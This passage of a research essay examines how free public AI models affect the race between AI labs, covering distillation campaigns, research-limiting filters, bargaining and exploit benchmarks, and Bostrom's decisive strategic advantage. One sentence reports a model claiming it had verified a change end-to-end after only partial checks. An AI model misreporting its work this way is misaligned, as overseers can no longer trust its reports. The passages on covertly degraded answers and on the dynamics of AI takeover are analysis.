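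The free models were also not good enough to test the strongest version of damping, because they stayed some months behind the frontier and left time to profit from a lead. Economic models of step-by-step innovation predict that such a baseline can speed up research, while one that followed almost immediately would slow it. Capacity was another limit. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand.

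If spending slows in 2027, either strong free models or a shortage of cash could explain it. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large companies was growing by about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing by about 23 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in.

### What would separate the explanations

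A better test would compare companies whose products were directly replaced by a free release to similar companies whose products were not. Suppose Zhipu and Alibaba had been expanding their research computing at the same rate before Kimi K3, and in the following year Zhipu's grew by 20 percent and Alibaba's by 60 percent. The difference would suggest that the release had discouraged Zhipu. If Zhipu's grew faster, that growth would look more like an attempt to escape the competition.

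The comparison would have to use computing for research rather than total spending, and few labs disclose how much computing they use for research. It would also have to account for financing, since a lab whose shares have just fallen by 35 percent may cut back because it cannot raise money, even if it still wants to compete. A replaced lab with a rich parent company would be a better test because a lack of financing would be less likely to explain any cutback.

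Even if labs whose models had been replaced by free ones clearly cut back, that would not show that the frontier had slowed, because the leaders might keep going or speed up. It would help to know which subjects the leaders invest in. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, a longer lag than its average across all subjects. If a leading lab kept its total research on trend but moved research into subjects like hacking and out of those where free models had nearly caught up, that would support a shift to private capability. Free models would have slowed the lab's investment only if its total research spending fell below that of similar labs without a free competitor.

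## How laggards use public models to catch up

A laggard can train its own model on a stronger public model's answers (distillation) or use the public model to help with its own AI research. Both tend to shorten the leader's lead, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shorter lead makes the leader less careful. Companies that host public models have begun to restrict both uses, partly to protect their own position.

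### Training on probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then it picks one. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a *student* model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger *teacher*. If the teacher gives token *i* probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, the student's loss is

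*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far reads "Take the tablets with" and only three tokens can follow. In each training step, the student's score for a token moves in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's current probability:

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push if the target is the teacher's probabilities | Push if the target is one answer, "water" |
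|---|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| **food** | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| **milk** | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

With the full probabilities, the student's loss is 0.90, and the lowest possible loss is 0.80. The student learns that "water" is the best choice and that "food" is twice as likely as "milk".

A rival with hosted access usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. If that token is "water", the student learns to prefer "water" but not that "food" is more likely than "milk". Repeating the prompt would eventually reveal the probabilities, but the rival would need about 400 answers to estimate the teacher's 20 percent probability for "food" to within about 2 points. If the teacher has open weights, anyone can run it and read every probability, so the rival learns more from each prompt.

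### Training on answers

A copier with hosted access to a model works mostly from the model's finished answers. It sends this teacher model many prompts, saves the replies and trains its own student model to make each token of those replies more likely.

Early attempts to imitate public models copied their style better than their ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on targeted tests of ability, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks their training data covered closely. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone, which convinced raters who did not check the facts. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that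 a lab would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data.

By 2025 students could start from much stronger base models. The new *reasoning models* also wrote out long workings before answering, so a copier could train on the method as well as the result. Two projects tested this on models of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with R1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used only 1,000 examples from a Google model. Their scores on a 2024 American mathematics competition, the AIME, were:

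| Model | Examples from a teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct** | None | 26.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B with its own reinforcement learning** | None | 47.0% |
| **s1** | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1** | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1** | | 60.0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1, teacher of the distilled Qwen** | | 79.8% |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. For a model of this size, copying R1 worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. Training s1 on a thousand examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and a version trained on 59,000 examples did about as well. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use what it already knew.

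Neither student beat its teacher, although s1 finished only one problem behind on a 30-problem exam. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of choosing questions and teachers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples. The model scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Its teacher, QwQ-32B, was weaker than DeepSeek's R1 on standard tests but produced better training data. A laggard may therefore learn a lot from a public model that is not the newest.

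These results come mostly from mathematics, science questions and coding, where a copier can check many answers and discard the wrong ones. They are weaker evidence for tasks like long-term planning, where a bad answer is hard to recognize.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

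| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Coding agents and use of software tools |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |

Even DeepSeek's total is 150 times the number of examples that s1 used. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

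Anthropic said that labs also used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model trained this way learns from grades on its own answers rather than by imitating the teacher's. It could in principle surpass the teacher at tasks where judging an answer is easier than writing one.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

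In September, Anthropic named seven labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). This was about nine times the February total for all three labs. In a joint advisory the same month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the core of these firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

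EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures show campaigns against particular models but do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $7.5 million at $25 per million tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many. The copied tokens might still matter out of proportion to their number, as s1's thousand examples did.

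Anthropic also has an interest in the question, because it competes with these labs and supports American limits on exports of advanced chips. It argues that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on copying and so does not show that the limits have failed.

#### Replies and legal remedies

DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said it had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but had not deliberately added such answers. This reply covers an older model and does not address what Anthropic reported in 2026. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

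The hosts' main legal claim is breach of contract. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, quotes the consumer terms and describes them as broad enough to cover any AI research. Contract claims are hard to enforce against a firm in China, and copyright probably helps even less. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and a model wrote the answers used for distillation. Some of the alleged conduct, such as paying with stolen credit cards, is illegal whether or not distillation is.

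Labs routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Fortune (2026) examined where industry standard practice begins. A general ban on distillation would therefore prohibit a lot of legitimate work. The American advisory instead describes what companies should look for and recommends ways to reduce the damage.

### What the defenses cost other users

Hosts can look for coordinated activity across accounts, share what they find with other companies, check customers' identities and make answers less useful for training. Many hosts already show only a summary of a model's reasoning. This gives copiers less to train on, but also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer.

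Identity checks most affect the people hosts used to trust easily. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because copiers exploited those routes most often. It also does not sell access to Claude in China, so the public baseline there is lower for ordinary users as well as for labs.

Claude Fable 5 had a filter for distillation, as well as filters for cybersecurity and biology. All three switched flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch. At a million sessions a day, up to 50,000 could still involve the weaker model.

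The filters also made it harder for outsiders to measure how good the public model was. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that the switch happened every time on the ProgramBench test. Some testers held back their private questions because Anthropic had changed its rules on keeping customers' data.

Even if a host tightens access to its model, a copier can buy records of other people's conversations with it, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct use. ClawBeat mentions such purchases from resellers. The host may see only a normal customer's session and never learn that another lab trained on it.

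### Asking for research advice

A laggard can ask a public model for advice while still doing its own research. It might ask the model to debug its training code, suggest an experiment or make a calculation run faster on its chips.

Models have improved rapidly at some of these tasks. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic reran the test on identical hardware in June 2026, the average speedups were:

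| Model | Speedup of the training code |
|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 4.0 times |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 16 times |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 33 times |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 70 times |

Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes Mythos 5 misjudging its own work. In one session, the model told an employee that it had verified a change "end-to-end" after running only partial checks, and the program failed as soon as the employee ran it.

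A large speedup on one task can produce a much smaller speedup for the whole project. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, models the work of Anthropic's researchers as limited by non-coding tasks. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the researcher's pace.

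Researchers' own estimates are a poor guide to the total gain from AI tools. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden. They thought afterward that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

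The best measurements of how much AI speeds up a whole lab come from the leaders. Anthropic judged in June that AI help fell well short of doubling its overall pace, and in September its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the effect was in line with trends. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

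A laggard using a public model might gain less than a leader using a private one, because the public model is older and the laggard has fewer chips for testing the model's suggestions. But the laggard is often trying to solve problems that others have already solved, and the model may be able to supply the published solutions.

The difference between an old advisor and a new one could grow quickly. *Model access for third-parties* uses forecasts from the AI Futures Project to show how much faster AI might make software research, depending on the age of the model:

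| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2028** | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| **February 2029** | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| **May 2029** | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

Under a forecast of extremely rapid progress, a lab using a three-month-old model would get about 70 percent of the leader's speedup in June 2028, but only 5 percent by May 2029. *Model access for third-parties* warns that these figures exaggerate the gap for outside safety researchers, whose work benefits less from AI. The warning does not apply to a rival lab, which does the kind of research the figures describe. If progress were that fast, a three-month delay could make otherwise equal access very unequal in practice.

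### Withholding help with AI research

In early June 2026, Anthropic published an essay saying that AI was doing a growing share of its research. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* quotes the essay's conclusion that "the human role is narrowing at each step in the AI development process". Five days after the essay, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with AI research for everyone outside the company.

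The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a model across many chips, or designing the chips. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would keep advancing and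 power would become less balanced.

Anthropic apologized the next day and made the safeguard visible. It now sent flagged requests in its apps to the latest Opus model and notified the user. The company said it still worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and warned that the visible version might block more innocent requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggests that Anthropic had preferred secrecy because someone trying to get around a filter learns from every visible refusal. But secrecy also kept users from reporting mistakes and would have let Anthropic widen the filter without anyone outside noticing.

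After the change to a visible filter, the public still got weaker help with frontier AI research than with most other subjects. Opus 4.8 achieved less than half of Mythos 5's average on the test of speeding up training code, partly because it tended to stop after one round of improvements. The restriction could matter even though it affects a small share of traffic, because very few organizations build frontier models and the blocked requests may be the ones that would help them most.

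In the 2013 race model, an advisor of this kind could make losing less harmful by giving everyone good medical, legal and scientific advice, without shortening the leader's lead. *Beware delaying public deployment* also mentions limiting use for AI research as a way to keep the benefits of public release while reducing its effect on the race.

However, the leader decides what counts as frontier research and can exempt itself. The filter can also catch safety research, which often uses the same methods. One user reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, had no access to a version of Fable without the research filter in mid-2026, according to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*. By contrast, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions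 for pre-release testing.

The restriction also works only if laggards have no good alternative. A lab that Anthropic blocks can use another company's model or run one with open weights. If the best unrestricted model were three months behind Fable, Anthropic's filter could set the lab back by at most about three months.

### What copying and advice leave out

#### Chips

Distillation can save a laggard much of the computing power that a leader spends on finding a good method, but it usually requires a student model that is already capable. The student models for s1 and DeepSeek began as Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. This argument is most convincing when the laggard uses the answers for reinforcement learning, because the student model then has to attempt each task many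 times.

China shows how large a shortage of computing capacity can be. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months if both used their chips equally well. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

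The capacity of one site doesn't show a whole country's capacity, and Chinese firms can spread work across several sites. Still, a model's advice can't quickly replace the missing chips. The model might suggest ten promising experiments, but a lab that can run only one has to guess which to try.

#### Data from users

A popular host sees what people ask for, where its model fails and which answers users accept. A copier can collect the model's answers without learning any of this. Buying conversations makes up for some of what it misses, and ClawBeat singles out Xiaomi for replaying its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude. But Xiaomi needed users to do this, and a laggard with few customers has to guess what people would want.

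#### Abilities that the public never sees

Distillation can copy only the answers a model gives. Someone who distills Fable 5 might learn from its best coding, but would mostly get answers from Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because of the filters. Distilling a public model with strong filters therefore works better in some subjects than in others, which may help explain why open-weight models trail further in hacking ability than on average.

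A lab can also keep the whole model private. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models that could do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Twelve of the 25 mentioned that release would help competitors, ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, and six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities. Ten mentioned labs' need for revenue and investment as a reason for release. If labs distill their largest models into cheaper ones and sell only those, as one researcher expected, rivals would have only the distilled models to copy.

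A leader can keep even the way it uses its internal models private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could accelerate other developers.

### Why copying cannot take the lead

A simple model shows what copying can achieve. Suppose a leader releases each model *d* months after its own staff start using it, and a laggard needs *k* months to copy it. If the leader's capability at time *t* is *C*(*t*), the laggard's is *C*(*t* − *d* − *k*), so its lag is

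lag = *d* + *k*.

As an example, take a release delay of two months and a copying time of four, close to the average gaps measured in 2026, although real laggards also do research of their own. If the leader gains 2 points a month on some scale of capability, the results are:

| | Release delay | Copying time | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 |
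| **Immediate release** | 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 |
| **Instant copying** | 2 months | 0 | 2 months | 4 |
| **Leader gains 4 points a month** | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 24 |

If the leader keeps improving, *C*(*t* − *d* − *k*) is below *C*(*t*) unless release is immediate and copying is instant. Even then, the laggard could only match the leader, because it would have nothing better to copy. If the leader improves faster, the capability gap grows even if the lag in months stays the same.

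A laggard that learns from several public models can slightly exceed the average score of each. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in coding, and another scores 70 and 90. A student that learned each subject from the stronger model and lost 5 points in copying would score 85 in both. That is above either model's average of 80, although the student would not be the best at either subject. According to the American advisory, Chinese firms do try to distill the best capabilities of each model.

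A laggard needs its own research to take a lasting lead. If it is 12 points behind and its research starts to yield 3 points a month while the leader's yields 2, it catches up after 12 months. If its research also yields 2, it never catches up. A public model that gives research advice can raise the laggard's rate, but the leader can use the same model and usually has a better one internally. The advice therefore changes who wins only if the laggard uses it better than the leader does, perhaps because it has more chips or a more promising approach.

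Copying still affects how long a leader can stop for safety work. In the starting case, suppose the leader pauses and keeps its newest model private, 4 points ahead of the public one. A laggard can match the public model in four months by copying, but copying takes it no further. If it can then gain 1 point a month through its own research, it catches up with the leader after another four months. That gives the leader eight months, enough for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. If the leader had released its newest model just before pausing, the laggard could have caught up in four months.

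## What a stronger model wins against a weaker one

A laggard that copies a public model usually ends up with a somewhat weaker model than the leader's. The size of the disadvantage depends on the task. Researchers have measured it by having unequal models bargain with each other and by giving models of different strength the same hacking tasks.

### Bargaining

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in a marketplace on the company's Slack. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and on what terms. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, and the employees exchanged the goods sold in one of those runs. In that run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186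 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each figure is about a fifth of the median price ($12) or an eighth of the mean ($20). In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The $2.68 and $2.45 estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

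The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. If a public advisor fell behind private ones, its users might not complain.

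*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine models bargain over 50 products, including cars, houses and electronics. The baseline was the price agreed between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator. Three weaker models got 7 to 14 percent less than the baseline when they sold to DeepSeek-R1, but paid only 1 to 2 percent more when they bought from it. Because a lower price comes out of the seller's profit, the sellers lost a larger share of their profit than of the price. If a product costs a seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14 percent lower price removes 70 percent of the profit.

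Some weaker models also failed to follow their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, accepted deals above its budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Later work suggests that general capability is only part of the explanation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, swapping which side had the stronger model shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points. But Alibaba's highly capable flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27 percent of the gains.

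The least capable models in that study accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the flagship models never did. An automatic profit check could prevent these losses without a better model. The experiment's settings also affected how agents divided the gains, and 90 percent of that variation came from how patient the prompts told the agents to be. A firm with a weaker model might therefore recover some of its losses by writing better instructions, although telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal.

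Other studies find an even weaker link between a model's strength and its bargaining results. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong correlation between a model's size and its results. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the outcome.

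In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 13 models bargained against the same simulated opponents. As a seller making the first offer, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on a measure of the gains it captured. In the same role, Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model that anyone could download, settled after four or five rounds and did about equally well, each scoring at least 0.75.

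### Hacking

GLM 5.1 did much worse at hacking. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave models 898 known flaws in real software and up to two hours to turn each one into a working attack:

| Model | Flaws exploited | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 157 | 17.5% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 120 | 13.4% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 54 | 6.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 15 | 1.7% |
| **GLM 5.1** | 4 | 0.4% |

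The gap widened when the researchers allowed six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding on new flaws well after two hours. The researchers ran these tests with the software's standard defenses off, and most of the attacks failed with them on.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws. It put Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The gap was larger in *ExploitBench* (2026), where Mythos Preview achieved the most serious level of attack on 18 of 41 browser flaws and no other model did so on any of them in the main test.

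The largest reported difference comes from Anthropic's own test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 produced 2. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that each attempt started from a known crash, that Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's protections, and that nobody had independently repeated the test.

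It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so some of the rise probably came from searching more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data. By contrast, Firefox's developers attributed to Mythos 271 of the 423 security fixes they made in April, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

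Ziegler (2026) reported in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer website flaws than Opus 4.6. But a cheaper model given more time could do better for the same money.

#### How much help the weaker models had

Several security companies reported that public models could find flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Two of these flaws appear in most of the tests, one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler one in OpenBSD. The results depended heavily on what the models received:

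| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISLE** | The faulty function, with background or a hint | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully explained it |
| **Semgrep** | The whole file, without hints | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts |
| **Vidoc** | The file, in pieces chosen by the model | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found it in 3 of 3 attempts | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, GPT-5.4 in none |

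For the AISLE test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort used small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. The OpenBSD prompt specified which kind of number handling to examine, which was a large part of the answer. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested three leading closed models and two others, and they did much better when shown only the faulty function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had each model divide the file into pieces, then examined each piece separately.

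Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's attempts. How people set up a search can therefore matter as much as which model they use.

Weak models also raise many false alarms. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, four still reported a flaw in most or all of their attempts. In *System Over Model*, Fort then used a cheap model to scan the entire core of FreeBSD, and the whole project cost less than $100. Fort's team found some real, previously unknown bugs this way, but only after reviewing the 30 to 40 most promising reports more closely. *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside test of the same scanner, found that only 1 of 30 reports from one run described a real defect. An extra filtering step cut the 30 to 5.

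AISLE and Vidoc sell security tools and benefit if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if Mythos looks exceptional. But neither AISLE nor Vidoc built a complete working attack with a public model. The evidence suggests that the private model's advantage over public ones was large for attackers, who needed to exploit a flaw, and much smaller for defenders, who mainly needed to find it.

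### From rating gaps to win rates

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express a difference in strength as a chance of winning. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points above has a 91 percent chance. A given difference in ability is worth more rating points in a contest where luck matters less, because the stronger model wins more often. The formula has the same form as the one Emery-Xu and colleagues use for races between states.

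The Elo gap between two models can depend heavily on whether draws count. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview exploited 66 flaws that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If only those 95 flaws count, Mythos Preview wins 69 percent of the time, a gap of about 140 points. If the other 803 flaws count as draws, which Elo usually treats as half a win, Mythos Preview scores only 52 percent, a gap of about 14 points.

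A single rating also cannot represent a model like Alibaba's flagship, whose bargaining results depend on its role and its opponent.

#### Many small contests

Suppose the loser of each contest pays the winner $1, and the stronger side is 100 points ahead. It gains an average of 28 cents per contest:

| Contests | Chance that the stronger side comes out ahead | Its average total gain |
|---|---|---|
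| **1** | 64% | $0.28 |
| **9** | 81% | $2.52 |
| **25** | 92% | $7.00 |
| **101** | 99.8% | $28.28 |

After 10,000 contests, the stronger side's gain would almost certainly be between $2,600 and $3,000. In a single contest, the weaker side wins 36 percent of the time, and even a side 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven.

Bargaining can therefore transfer a lot of money even when each deal is only slightly lopsided. If a retailer's customers spend $1 billion a year through agents that overpay by 2 percent, the retailer gains about $20 million, while a customer who spends $500 loses about $10. This assumes that every deal goes through agents and that customers keep using them.

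Repetition has a different effect when one success is enough, as it may be for someone trying to break into a network. Suppose a network has 20 known flaws of average difficulty, and each model succeeds on each flaw independently at its *ExploitGym* rate. Mythos Preview would have a 98 percent chance of exploiting at least one, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for GLM 5.1. The extra chances nearly erase a private model's lead if it is small, but not if it is large.

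### Longer contests and opponents who adapt

All of these comparisons used short tasks, which may understate the advantage of a stronger model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed it. Small differences at each step can compound. In a 20-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes the attack 36 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes it 12 percent of the time.

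Project Deal's fixed rules may also have exaggerated the stronger model's advantage, because nobody could switch models or revise their instructions after a bad deal. Real customers can compare several offers, insist on fixed prices or leave the market. They could also have a publicly available model check a contract before they sign it, even if that model bargains less well than the seller's.

Nobody was defending the software in the hacking tests, whereas real defenders repair flaws, watch for intrusions and use AI models themselves. Anthropic expects the advantage to go to whichever side gets the most out of these tools, which could be attackers at first and defenders in the long run. But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone repairs it. By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, and Help Net Security counted only 97 completed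 fixes.

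## How large a lead would confer dominance

A company whose model wins most bargains and breaks into more software has an advantage but does not rule anyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a much larger lead, one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Nobody else could stop the holder from using this advantage, though the holder might never use it.

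Market leadership is much weaker than dominance. An AI company could have nearly every customer in the world and still depend on chipmakers that can stop supplying it and a government that can seize its data centers. Military superiority can also fall well short of dominance. From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs but did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

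A good free AI advisor reduces the profit from winning an AI race by taking customers away from the winner. It reduces the winner's ability to dominate only by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist.

### Past lags and the speed of a takeoff

Bostrom looked at earlier technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and spaceflight, and found that the runner-up typically lagged by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik and sent an astronaut into space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

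Whether a lag of that size would be decisive depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the time AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted days, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if it lasted months or years.

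In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year and the second project is six months behind. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. After that the AI does most of it, and progress is faster. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader has a superintelligence by month 12, while its rival's AI still relies mainly on people to improve it until month 15.

### Whether a gradual takeoff could produce a winner

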